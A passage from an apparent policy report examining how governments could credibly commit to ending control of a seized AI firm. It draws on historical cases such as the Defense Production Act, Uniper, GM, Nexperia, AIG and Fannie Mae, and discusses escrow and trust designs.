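A renewal date can still be useful if Congress uses it to rewrite the law. The DPA Modernization Act, whose weak rule on selling shares came up earlier, would extend the powers to September 30, 2031. It would also limit the president's priority orders to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that a House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but that no companion bill had appeared in the Senate by August. The limit would restrain a president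 less than it seems to, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and renew them every year.

Officials have kept starting new projects despite the short extensions. In October 2026, with about nine weeks left on the act, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a limited wartime tool has become a general way for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defense. The number of renewals doesn't measure this growth. The act now has fewer parts than the original, but presidents have used what is left for purposes as different as missiles and baby formula.

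### A surveillance power that did lapse

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain almost any business record relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The National Security Agency also used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it nine times, for periods ranging from a few weeks to several years.

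On June 1, 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the phone records program, Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed because the Senate missed the deadline to renew it. Congress restored it the next day but banned bulk collection. Here the expiry date gave critics leverage, because intelligence officials needed a new law and the critics had enough votes to demand a change in return.

Section 215 lapsed for the last time on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate each passed a bill to revive it, but the versions differed. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. More than five years later, Congress had still not restored the power.

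Several things made this lapse easy to accept. The National Security Agency had already shut down its phone records program in 2019, after technical problems and few results, so the government was losing a power it valued less than before. The president, who usually defends executive powers, opposed renewal. The law also let investigators keep using section 215 for investigations begun, or offenses committed, before the expiry date. For everything else, an older and narrower law covering the records of hotels, car rental companies, storage facilities and transport companies came back into force.

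A similar exception could make an exit date for an AI firm ineffective. If a takeover law let officials finish any security investigation begun before the deadline, they could open a broad one in the final week.

### A deadline that Brussels enforces

A government can also promise its exit to an outside body that has some power over it. Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia cut deliveries and it had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices. Germany rescued the company and ended up with about 99 percent of the shares. EU law restricts government aid to companies, so the European Commission had to approve the rescue. It approved it in December 2022 on the condition that Germany cut its stake to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028.

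Germany could not lawfully have gone ahead without the Commission's approval, so the Commission could insist on an exit date while the government was still desperate to act. Neither a German minister nor the parliament can move the date alone. If Germany ignores the date, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice.

Under related promises, Uniper has sold businesses that the Commission told it to sell, and in March 2025 it paid the government about €2.6 billion because it had received more aid than it needed. The main promise, to reduce the government's stake, is still untested. At the end of 2025 Germany owned as much of Uniper as it had three years earlier and was considering both a direct sale and a public share offering.

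Germany could meet the condition in full and still have a veto through the stake it is allowed to keep. Under German company law, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to the company's articles and other major decisions.

The Commission might not hold Germany to the exact date either. After Britain rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland, the Commission required the bank to sell about 300 branches by the end of 2013. It later extended the deadline to 2017, and then let the bank pay for measures to help its competitors instead. The usual penalty for unlawful aid is that the Commission can order the government to recover the money from the company, but if Germany still owns nearly all of Uniper, it would mostly be paying itself.

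The United States has no equivalent of the Commission, so no outside body could make an American takeover of an AI lab conditional on a later sale, and Congress would be unlikely to create one. An EU country that took over an AI firm with public money might well need the Commission's approval, so a sale condition of this kind is more realistic for France's Mistral than for OpenAI.

### Stakes that nobody had to sell

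When Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program on October 3, 2008, it set a deadline for buying assets but none for selling them. The Treasury could make new commitments until the end of 2009, and the Treasury secretary used the one extension the law allowed to move that deadline to October 3, 2010. The law expressly allowed the Treasury to keep what it had bought. The program put money into 707 banks, and a few still had not repaid it ten years later.

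This end date worked as a limited promise to stay out, because the Treasury could not use the program to rescue another company after October 2010. But it did not stop Congress from passing a new rescue law for the pandemic in March 2020, under which the Treasury took warrants in the major airlines. If Congress copied the 2008 program for AI firms, officials could not use it to acquire more labs after the deadline, but they could keep the labs they already had permanently.

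A government may give up its stake in a company even without a legal deadline, as the US did with General Motors. The Treasury put about $50 billion into the company and held 60.8 percent of the shares after GM's 2009 bankruptcy. A public share offering in November 2010 cut that to about a third. In December 2012 the Treasury announced that it would sell the rest within 12 to 15 months, and it sold the last shares on December 9, 2013, within the time it had promised. Taxpayers lost roughly $10 billion on the investment.

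That loss makes the exit more impressive, since officials could have argued for waiting until the share price recovered. But they had little reason to keep the company. The Obama administration called itself a reluctant shareholder, opponents mocked the carmaker as "Government Motors", and GM's executives wanted to escape the limits on their pay that came with the rescue. The promise therefore had what Shepsle called motivational credibility. The government's takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 had no end date either, and the government still controlled them 17 years later.

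Congress also set a deadline in the Federal Control Act of 1918, which required the government to give up control of the railroads within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification. The government returned them on March 1, 1920.

In April 2025, Britain chose not to set an end date for new powers over steel companies. The Chinese company Jingye, which owned British Steel, was about to close the country's last two blast furnaces that made steel from iron ore. Parliament met on a Saturday and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act lets ministers tell a steel company how to use its plant, and run the plant themselves if the company refuses. Breaking such an order is a crime.

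Opposition members asked for a sunset clause, arguing that Parliament had passed very broad powers with almost no time to examine them and should have to look at them again. Ministers replied that they didn't want the powers for longer than necessary but could not know how long that would be, and they offered regular reports to Parliament instead. A reasonable argument for the ministers' position is that a blast furnace that cools down may never restart, and with a fixed date, Jingye would have known how long it had to wait before it could close the plant.

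However, the powers continue by default even when ministers report to Parliament. At the end of 2025, Jingye still owned British Steel, ministers still controlled the plant, and the government was spending more than £1 million a day to keep it going. A sunset clause might not have brought a sale any closer, but it would have forced a vote on what the government intended to do with the company.

### Intelsat and a temporary AGI project

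An end date can also commit people to negotiate a replacement. In August 1964, 11 countries signed an interim agreement to build a global system of communications satellites, which became Intelsat. The United States had the technology and therefore most of the power. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system and started with about 61 percent of the shares and votes. Other countries accepted this partly because the agreement was temporary. It called for a report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements, which were meant to take effect by January 1970.

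The permanent agreements took effect on February 12, 1973, three years late. Negotiations had begun in February 1969 and taken more than two years, and governments then had to ratify the result. The United States was under no pressure to hurry, because the interim agreement remained in force until its replacement was ready. The other members still got much of what they wanted. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the new board, and Comsat gave up its role as manager over the following years.

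In January 2026, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposed a similar arrangement for AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Nine founding countries would fund the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project without permission. The treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

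*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) explains why the project should be temporary. If AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Nobody knows how to design one well, and people will do better after more thought and with AGI's help, so it would be a mistake to fix the rules permanently now. Forethought presents both notes as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

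The draft sets a deadline but no rule for what happens if it is missed. If it followed the Intelsat agreement, the old terms would continue, and the country that benefited most from them would have little reason to hurry. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and amending the treaty would require two-thirds, so it could block any new arrangement it disliked. The start of the five-year period could also be disputed. An expert committee might have to decide when AGI had arrived, and a government that liked the interim terms would have a reason to contest the finding until 2045.

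Satellites also made the United States richer and better connected, but they did not let it ignore the other members. In Forethought's scenario, AGI might. According to its note on world government, a project with such a lead could hand power back to others, but this "would be the project's choice". Staying in control would then be most valuable just when the deadline arrived, and the other members would have little left to threaten the project with.

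Forethought tries to deal with this by physical means. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of those countries agreed. Intelsat had nothing comparable. These measures would be worth far more than the date in the treaty if they still worked against a government aided by the most capable AI in the world.

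Even complete success would not free the owners of an AI firm from government control, because the permanent arrangement would be another agreement among governments. The project would own the models, and transferring the rights to a private company would require a two-thirds vote.

### How far the cases carry over

In these cases, stricter deadlines did not lead to shorter periods of government control. Germany faced a new deadline every six months with Rosneft and is still in control, while the United States had no deadline with General Motors and left in about four and a half years. The governments' aims seem to explain more than the deadlines do. Germany needed the refineries to keep running and could not easily sell them, while the Obama administration was eager to stop owning a carmaker.

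Legislators tend to demand an end date when they are most afraid that a power will become permanent. If they are right to be afraid, powers with end dates will last longer on average than those without, even if each date shortens the control it applies to. A longer average therefore doesn't show that end dates make governments stay longer. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar takeovers with and without dates, and there are far too few of them.

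Counting renewal decisions instead of measures can also make expiry dates look less effective than they are. Suppose there are 20 takeovers. Ten end at their first expiry date, and the other ten end only after ten renewals each. Of the 120 decisions, 100 are renewals, or 83 percent, which suggests that expiry dates hardly ever work, even though half of the takeovers ended on time. The 53 renewals of the Defense Production Act and the 46 renewals of the Iran emergency likewise describe only two measures.

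Long-lived powers are also easier to notice. Researchers write about the Defense Production Act because it still exists, and few people remember the requisition power that expired in 1953. A full count of temporary economic controls would probably include many that ended quietly after a war. But a power that has lapsed on paper may continue under another law, as military priority orders did in 1991, so a full count could also overstate how many powers ended.

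The owners of an AI firm have a more specific reason to be cautious about relying on the cases where governments gave up powers or stakes on time. The government gave up its stake in General Motors after the emergency had passed, when the company was no more useful to it than any other carmaker. The requisition power expired as a war was ending, and section 215 expired after its largest program had closed. An AI lab could become more useful to the government with each month of the takeover, and none of the governments in these cases had to give up something that was becoming more useful to them.

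## Holding the owners' shares in escrow

A government that buys an AI firm has to find a buyer before it can give up control, and Germany has owned nearly all of Uniper for years without finding one. An escrow would avoid this because the owners would never sell. A custodian would hold their shares during the takeover, the government would vote them, and on a set date the custodian would give them back. The evidence on how this might work for an AI firm comes from companies in other industries, mainly a dye company, a chipmaker and American defense contractors.

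### From deposit to release

The first step is to move the owners' shares to the custodian. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and in Delaware a company's stock ledger determines who may vote. The custodian would replace the owners on the ledger, and a separate agreement would record that the shares still belonged to the owners. This step fails if it leaves out shares with important voting rights. At Anthropic, for example, a trust holds a special class of stock that can elect most of the board. A government would want those votes too, and if it got them outside the escrow, the escrow would not oblige it to give them back.

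The custodian then gives the government a proxy, which is written permission to vote someone else's shares. The proxy should state that it expires on the release date, because if the custodian has to revoke it, a slow or frightened custodian leaves the government in control. Even after the proxy expires, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect new ones, so the government's directors should sign their resignations at the start, effective on the release date.

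While the proxy lasts, the government holds a majority of the votes and can do almost anything with the company. It could merge the firm into a federal laboratory or license its models to the military for free, and the custodian would later return every share in a firm worth little. The agreement therefore has to list decisions that still need the owners' consent. Returning the shares also wouldn't give the owners control over any copies of the model weights that the government keeps.

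The owners could get their shares back on a fixed date or when the firm passes a test, such as showing that it can operate the model safely. A test ties the release more closely to the danger, but unlike a date, it requires someone to certify that the firm has passed. A cabinet secretary with that job could keep declining. A court or a panel of engineers would have less reason to stall, but would depend on the government for access to the models. A safer design would release the shares automatically on a fixed date unless the panel finds in writing that a named danger continues. Each finding might delay the release by 90 days, up to a year in total.

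The custodian must deliver the shares on that date unless a stated exception applies. Some exceptions are hard to avoid, such as a court order or sanctions on a particular owner. Private escrow agreements usually also let an agent who receives conflicting instructions keep the property, or hand it to a court, until the dispute is resolved. That protects the agent from lawsuits, but here it would let the government delay the release just by objecting. The agreement could instead require the custodian to deliver the shares unless a court has upheld an objection.

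A federal agency would make a poor custodian because it takes orders from the president. A large bank is more independent, but the government regulates it and may be one of its customers. Using a Swiss bank would help less than it seems to, because American law can reach shares in an American company wherever the certificates are kept. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made the Silesian-American Corporation cancel on its books share certificates held by Swiss banks and issue new ones to the American government.

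The agreement also has to cover what happens to the shares while they are in escrow. Any dividends can go straight to the owners, though AI labs that are still spending heavily on computing are unlikely to pay them. Staff shares matter more, because engineers at these firms get much of their pay in stock and options, which they turn into cash when the company arranges a sale to investors. If the escrow froze those sales, many might leave. The agreement could instead let the sales continue, with the buyer taking the seller's place in the escrow. When an employee exercises an option, the company issues a new share, which should go to the custodian on the same terms as the rest.

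### Every share back, but less of the firm

A custodian can return every share it received and still leave the owners with a smaller part of the firm. Suppose a firm is worth $300 billion and its owners deposit all 1 billion shares, worth $300 each. The board that the government elected then issues 500 million new shares to a public fund at $100 each, raising $50 billion. The firm is now worth $350 billion, divided among 1.5 billion shares, so each share is worth about $233. On the release date the owners get back all 1 billion shares, but they now own only two-thirds of the firm. They have lost about $67 billion, which the fund has gained.

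| New shares issued | Price of each | Owners' part of the firm | Value of the owners' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | $300 billion |
| 500 million | $300 | 67% | $300 billion |
| 500 million | $100 | 67% | $233 billion |
| 1.5 billion | $300 | 40% | $300 billion |
| 1.5 billion | $100 | 40% | $180 billion |

A rule that new shares must sell at a fair price protects the owners' money but not their control. In the fourth row, the owners' shares have lost no value on paper, but the public fund can outvote the owners. If the government controls the fund, it keeps control of the firm without interfering with the escrow.

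Banning new shares would be too strict, because an AI lab may need tens of billions of dollars during a takeover. The usual protection for existing owners is to give them the first chance to buy new shares, but in the third row they would have to find $50 billion, and an engineer with a small holding couldn't take part. The firm could instead issue shares without votes, or shares that it may buy back on the release date for what the fund paid plus interest. Buying them back would give the owners the whole firm again, provided the firm had the cash.

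### The Pentagon's voting trusts

For decades, American defense contracting has used arrangements that separate votes from ownership. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and if a foreign owner controls it, the Pentagon may require that owner to give up its say in how the company is run. In a voting trust, the owner transfers legal title to the shares to trustees, who vote them. In a proxy agreement, the owner keeps title and hands over only the votes. Either way, the people voting the shares are American citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and the government must approve them.

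The foreign owner keeps the economic value of its shares. The agreement can also require the owner's consent for a few large decisions, including a merger, a sale of most of the assets, a pledge of the company's stock, dissolution and bankruptcy. A lawyer drafting an escrow for an AI firm could start from that list and add the issuance of new shares.

These arrangements show that a company can operate for years while other people vote its owner's shares. They are much weaker evidence about whether a government would give up control. The owner accepts the arrangement in order to win contracts and can end it by selling the company or giving up classified work. The Pentagon wants to keep a foreign parent away from secrets and has no particular wish to run the company. The trustees also use their own judgment, so the arrangement is closer to an independent trust than to an escrow.

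### General Aniline and Film

General Aniline and Film made dyes and photographic film in the United States. A Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel, owned most of it, but American officials believed that the real owner was the German chemical company IG Farben. In February 1942 the government seized more than 90 percent of the shares. The wartime law gave the government full title to them, so the Alien Property Custodian, the official who soon took charge of seized enemy property, was not holding them in escrow. The government chose the company's directors for the next 23 years.

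Interhandel sued in 1948 to get the shares back, saying that it was a neutral Swiss company. To protect claimants, the law required the government to keep the disputed property until the case was over. The case dragged on, partly because Swiss secrecy law stopped Interhandel from handing over bank records that an American court had demanded. The rule that kept the government from selling the shares also gave it a reason to keep running the company. An escrow agreement that lets the custodian wait for the courts could likewise give the custodian a reason to keep control.

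Congress also changed the terms while the government held the shares. In 1948 it barred the return of seized property to German and Japanese owners, and in 1962 it allowed the government to sell a seized company even while someone was suing to get it back. The government and Interhandel settled the next year. In March 1965 the government sold its shares to a group of banks for about $329 million, and Interhandel got a little over a third of the money.

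Officials suspected Interhandel of being a front for the enemy in wartime, and its claim was weak. The claim was still worth more than $100 million after two decades, because the government could not give buyers a clean title without settling it. American owners of an AI lab would have a much stronger claim.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology and money out of the company. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staff for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).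 The minister could also block or reverse company decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Taylor Wessing notes that the text of the law doesn't spell out these powers or set criteria for using them.

A court put the shares in custody a week later, in a separate case. Members of Nexperia's management had asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to step in. On October 7 it suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says that the shares still belong to Yuching, a Wingtech subsidiary, which has only lost its voting majority for the duration of the case. Yuching kept one share so that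 it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information. An escrow for an AI firm could also leave the owners one share, since owners with no information can't tell whether the government is stripping the firm of its assets.

China responded to the minister's order by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to worry about running out of chips. On November 19, seven weeks after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it, but the shares stayed in custody. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stressed that the government had not made the custody decision and was not responsible for it.

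The minister therefore could not have returned the shares to please China even if he had wanted to. The owner of an AI firm would want the custodian to be independent when the government wants to keep control, but that independence can also cause delays when the government wants to give up control.

The minister's order had a one-year limit, but the custody has no end date. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and said the measures would continue until a party asked to end them and the court decided they were no longer necessary. One of its reasons was a split between Nexperia's Chinese operations and the rest of the company that developed after the custody began. According to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*, an adviser to the Dutch Supreme Court gave non-binding advice in June to reject the owner's appeals against the original measures.

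As of November 2026, two court appointees control Nexperia's Dutch parent company. Guido Dierick is the temporary director and Arnold Croiset van Uchelen administers the shares. They say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries. On November 11 the court confirmed that they may look for a long-term solution, and they are now asking investors about buying a minority or majority stake in the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports their statement that they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech says they had already proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and let outside investors take control of the rest, a plan it calls expropriation.

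The court also ordered Wingtech to drop parts of a lawsuit in Dongguan, China, and set fines totaling up to €300 million if it disobeys the ruling. Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China, where the Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, along with its stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. A custodian of shares in an American AI lab could face the same problem if the lab had data centers or staff in a country whose courts sided against the custodian.

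Wingtech still owns the shares, but it wrote down the value of its stake by 8.95 billion yuan in its 2025 accounts, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

Nexperia is an imperfect comparison, because the court was dealing with suspected mismanagement and says the minister's order played no role in its decision. But its custodian holds the shares until a test is met, not until a set date, and after 13 months he is helping to explore a sale that might leave the owner with a minority stake. To prevent this, an escrow agreement for an AI firm would need to say that the custodian may do nothing with the shares except return them.

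### Selling the government's own shares by formula

If the government has bought its shares, a custodian can't return them to anyone, but a formula can determine when they are sold. Arnab Datta, of the policy group Employ America, argued for such a formula about a year into President Trump's second term. He was writing about federal stakes in companies such as Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials, and did not apply the idea to AI labs. He would judge a government stake by whether the government has legal authority to buy it, what purpose it serves, whether another tool would work better, and whether an exit strategy is set in advance.

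Datta wants to automate the sale because officials with a choice will come under pressure to keep the shares after they have served their purpose. If the sale is automatic, "there would be no 'decision' to make", and so none to lobby over. Companies and officials can still lobby over the formula, but they have to do it before anyone knows what the shares will be worth.

He suggests choosing a trigger for the sale that fits the government's reason for buying the shares. If the government backed a young company, its stake could be sold first when the company offers stock to the public. If the government was waiting for a technology to mature, the sale could start when the company reached a set level of production. For large stakes, he suggests hiring a private firm to handle the sale, as the Treasury did after the 2008 crisis while keeping the final decisions for itself. In 2010, for example,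 Morgan Stanley sold much of the Treasury's Citigroup stock under a trading plan written in advance.

A public offering seems a natural trigger for an AI lab, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced one. But the board decides when to hold an offering, and a government that has elected the board can delay it, so the rule would also need a final date. One offering might not be enough. If the government owns 30 percent of a lab and the offering covers 10 percent of the company, the government still owns 20 percent even if every share sold was its own. A second rule could make it sell another 5 percent of the company each quarter, so that it would sell its remaining shares within a year.

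Production targets suit AI labs badly. It is easy to check whether a factory makes a certain number of magnets a month, but a lab that already sells its models to millions of people would meet most commercial targets on the first day. A safety target would have to change with every new model, and somebody would have to decide what the new target should be.

Datta admits that a formula works poorly when a company misses its target after making real progress, or needs more money to survive. The government then has to choose between selling at a bad moment and using its discretion after all. It would face that choice often with an AI lab, which needs new money all the time. A formula also commits the government to selling the shares to whoever will buy them, so the original owners might get nothing back unless they can afford to buy.

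### If the legislature takes the shares anyway

The main objection to an escrow is that a legislature can rewrite it. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could pass a law that moves the release date, replaces the custodian or takes the shares. General Aniline's former owner saw the rules change twice. The value of an escrow is that the government would have to pass such a law to keep control.

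A government that holds the shares itself can keep control by doing nothing, whereas an escrow ends its votes on the release date unless it acts against the custodian. If Congress set up the escrow by law, the president would need Congress to change that law or would have to find authority in another statute. Changing the law might take months in a divided Congress, but it might also take a day, as passing the 2025 steel law did in the British Parliament. Owners therefore shouldn't count on a delay if both parties are frightened.

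Escrow would also make it harder for the government to delay the return of the shares quietly. The government could privately agree on a delay with directors it had appointed, but a custodian would have a written duty to deliver the shares to thousands of investors and employees who know the date. The agreement can require the custodian to publish any request for a delay within a day or two.

The escrow also changes what the owners can claim in court. They still own identifiable shares, and a document specifies when the government's right to vote those shares ends, so they don't have to rely on a claim for breach of contract. If Congress passes a law to keep the shares, the owners have a strong takings claim, though the government will probably keep the firm.

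If the president keeps the shares without such a law, the owners may get the firm itself back. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies still owned the mills, and no statute authorized the seizure. On June 2 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the seizure, and Truman returned the mills the same day.

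## Handing control to an independent trust

A trust gives the shares or their votes to trustees, who have legal duties and can decide when and how the government leaves. A custodian can only follow the escrow agreement, even if a new danger appears just before the release date. The closest proposal for AI firms, the commission in Senator Sanders's June 2026 bill, is meant to be permanent. The evidence about temporary arrangements comes from an insurer, two British banks and two American mortgage companies, all rescued in the 2008 crisis.

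Trustees help only if they want something different from what officials want. Suppose another year of control over an AI firm is worth 10 to the officials who have it and 4 to the public, while the owners lose 5. The officials will keep control, but trustees who weigh the public's gain against the owners' loss will give it up. If the danger grows and the year becomes worth 8 to the public, the same trustees will keep control, which a fixed exit date would not allow. This flexibility leaves the owners less certain when government control will end, because that depends on the trustees' judgment and on whoever can replace the trustees.

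### The AIG trust agreement

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The terms required AIG to issue stock convertible into about 77.9 percent of its common shares. The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a trust would avoid the conflicts and "legal impediments" that could arise if the government or the bank controlled the world's largest insurer.

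The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement*, signed on January 16, 2009, gave the votes to three trustees. Jill Considine had chaired the company that settles most American stock trades, Chester Feldberg had chaired Barclays Americas, and Douglas Foshee ran a pipeline company. No trustee could work for the New York Fed, the Treasury Department or AIG, or have a parent, spouse or child who did. The trustees could not join AIG's board or elect anyone to it who had held a senior job at the New York Fed or the Treasury in the past year.

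The New York Fed appointed the trustees after consulting the Treasury, and also chose their successors. When Foshee resigned in February 2010, it replaced him with Peter Langerman, a fund manager. The owners of an AI firm would want a say in choosing trustees. They could borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side names one person and those two choose a third.

Removing a trustee was fairly easy. The other two could do it together if they believed in good faith that it would serve the trust. The New York Fed could also do it without going to court, after consulting the Treasury, if it reasonably determined that a trustee was untrustworthy or neglecting the job. In an AI emergency, an official could easily describe a trustee who insisted on giving up control of the firm as neglectful, so an agreement for an AI firm should require a court to approve any removal.

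The AIG trust existed "for the sole benefit of the Treasury", and the trust agreement gave outsiders no rights. The trustees, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), told Congress that they had to vote the shares in the Treasury's best interests and with a view to maximizing the value of AIG's stock. AIG's private shareholders, who still owned about a fifth of the company, could not enforce these duties. If a trust for an AI firm had the same beneficiary, its trustees would owe no duties to the firm's former owners.

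Naming the owners as beneficiaries would let them sue trustees who kept control too long, but it would also give the trustees a reason to give up control while a model was still dangerous. The agreement could require the trustees to serve public safety for as long as an outside panel found that a named danger continued, and to serve the owners after that.

On most matters the trustees could vote as they liked, but the agreement instructed them to support a few changes to AIG's charter, such as raising the number of authorized common shares from 5 billion to 19 billion. It also recorded the New York Fed's "nonbinding views" that repaying the government and avoiding disruption in financial markets were both consistent with maximizing the value of the stock. When the agreement was unclear, the trustees could decline to act, but they had to follow any written instructions from the New York Fed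 that settled the point.

AIG paid the trust's bills, including $100,000 a year for each trustee, and the New York Fed controlled the defense of any lawsuit against the trust. This funding was probably enough for three people who voted shares and hired advisers. Trustees of an AI lab would also need engineers to check what officials told them about the newest model, and computing power to run their own tests. If the money came from a firm whose directors wanted the takeover to continue, those directors could make the trustees dependent on the firm's experts. The government could instead pay several years' budget into the trust at the start.

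The agreement described the trust as irrevocable but let the Federal Reserve's board in Washington revoke or change it by withdrawing or amending its authorization for the rescue. The New York Fed and the trustees could also jointly amend the agreement to deal with a development that nobody had anticipated at signing. If a government took over an AI firm on similar terms, almost every new model could count as such a development.

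### How the government got its shares back

The trustees had to write a plan for selling the stock, but the agreement set no date. They were to finish selling within a "reasonably practicable time" after AIG's credit line had ended and the Treasury had sold some other AIG stock it owned directly. They also needed the New York Fed's approval for any sale. A government that wanted to keep AIG could therefore have blocked a sale without removing any trustees.

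The trustees never sold the company. On January 14, 2011, they converted the stock into common shares and transferred them to the Treasury, and the trust dissolved, according to *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections*, part of the New Bagehot Project's Yale collection on financial crises. The Treasury then sold its shares at a profit in six public offerings, the last in December 2012. The trust shows that outsiders can vote a government's shares for two years. It is much weaker evidence that trustees can make a government give up its stake, since the Treasury made the final decisions and wanted to sell.

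The trust also left the legality of the takeover in doubt. AIG's former largest shareholder, Starr International, sued over the stake. In 2015 a federal judge found that the New York Fed had no authority to demand AIG's shares in return for a loan, but awarded nothing because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Starr had no right to bring the claim. After the crisis, Congress stopped the Fed from lending to single failing companies in this way, so repeating the arrangement with an AI firm would require a new law.

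### Britain's bank shares

Britain put the bank shares it acquired in the crisis into UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a company it set up in November 2008. Most of UKFI's board came from finance, and the company was supposed to manage the shares commercially, without running the banks. It operated at arm's length from the government, but the Treasury owned it, and UKFI needed the chancellor's agreement to sell shares. Its directors therefore had less formal independence than AIG's trustees.

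The largest holding was the Royal Bank of Scotland, later renamed NatWest. The government put in £45.5 billion, and its stake peaked at about 84 percent. UKFI did not sell any of these shares until August 2015, when it sold about 5 percent of the bank at 330 pence a share. The government had paid an average of 502 pence, so it lost roughly £1.1 billion on that sale. By the time its stake fell below half in March 2022, another government company had taken over UKFI's work. The government sold its last shares on May 30, 2025, having recovered about £35 billion, £10.5 billion less than it put in.

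UKFI also managed the government's 43 percent stake in Lloyds, and finished selling it in May 2017 at a small gain. The Lloyds exit was fairly quick while the RBS exit was very slow, and the banks' condition explains more of that difference than UKFI's design does. RBS lost money every year from 2008 to 2016 and faced a large American fine for selling bad mortgage securities, which discouraged buyers.

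A duty to get a good price also gives managers a reason to wait. By May 2025 NatWest's shares had risen above 500 pence, so anyone who had argued against selling at 330 could say that waiting had been right. The American government accepted a loss on GM and sold its stake years earlier. Trustees of an AI firm with the same duty could find a reason to wait in almost any market. They would hope for a recovery if the shares were falling, and selling would look foolish if the shares were doubling every year. Their instructions would need to specify how much money they may give up to sell on time.

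Ministers found it hard to keep out of the bank's affairs. In 2014 RBS dropped a plan to pay bonuses of up to twice salary after UKFI said it would vote against it. In July 2023, when the government's stake was down to about 39 percent, the chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted having discussed the politician Nigel Farage's account with a journalist. The board backed her, but she resigned within hours, after reports that the prime minister and chancellor had serious concerns, and ministers did not need to use the government's votes. Trustees can keep officials from controlling the government's shares in an AI lab, but they cannot stop officials from putting pressure on its chief executive directly.

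### A "time out" that has lasted 18 years

The United States took a different approach with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee the securities made from them. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put both into conservatorship. A conservator takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders, but the shareholders keep their shares. American Banker's *Government Seizes Fannie, Freddie* reported that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson stressed the steps were temporary, calling them a "time out" that would let Congress and the next administration decide what to do.

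Congress never decided the future of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. Layton (2022), who ran Freddie Mac from 2012 to 2019, argues in *When Will Government Control of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae End?* that a handful of decisions under four administrations together extended government control far longer than anyone would have predicted. Layton saw arguably no end to it.

In August 2012 the Treasury made the decision that did most to block an exit. It had supported the companies in return for a dividend of 10 percent a year on the money they had drawn. Now it would take everything they earned beyond a small reserve, which would shrink over time. In 2013 the companies paid about $130 billion, when the old dividend would have been roughly $19 billion. FHFA signed the change for the companies and the Treasury signed for itself, so the government was on both sides of the contract.

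The profit sweep made the conservatorship very valuable to the Treasury and stopped the companies from becoming strong enough to leave it. FHFA wrote that running the companies this way was not sustainable in the long term, and that they could not rebuild capital under the Treasury's terms. By 2019 they had paid the Treasury over $300 billion, after receiving about $191 billion in support. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million over the sweep, a tiny fraction of what the Treasury had collected.

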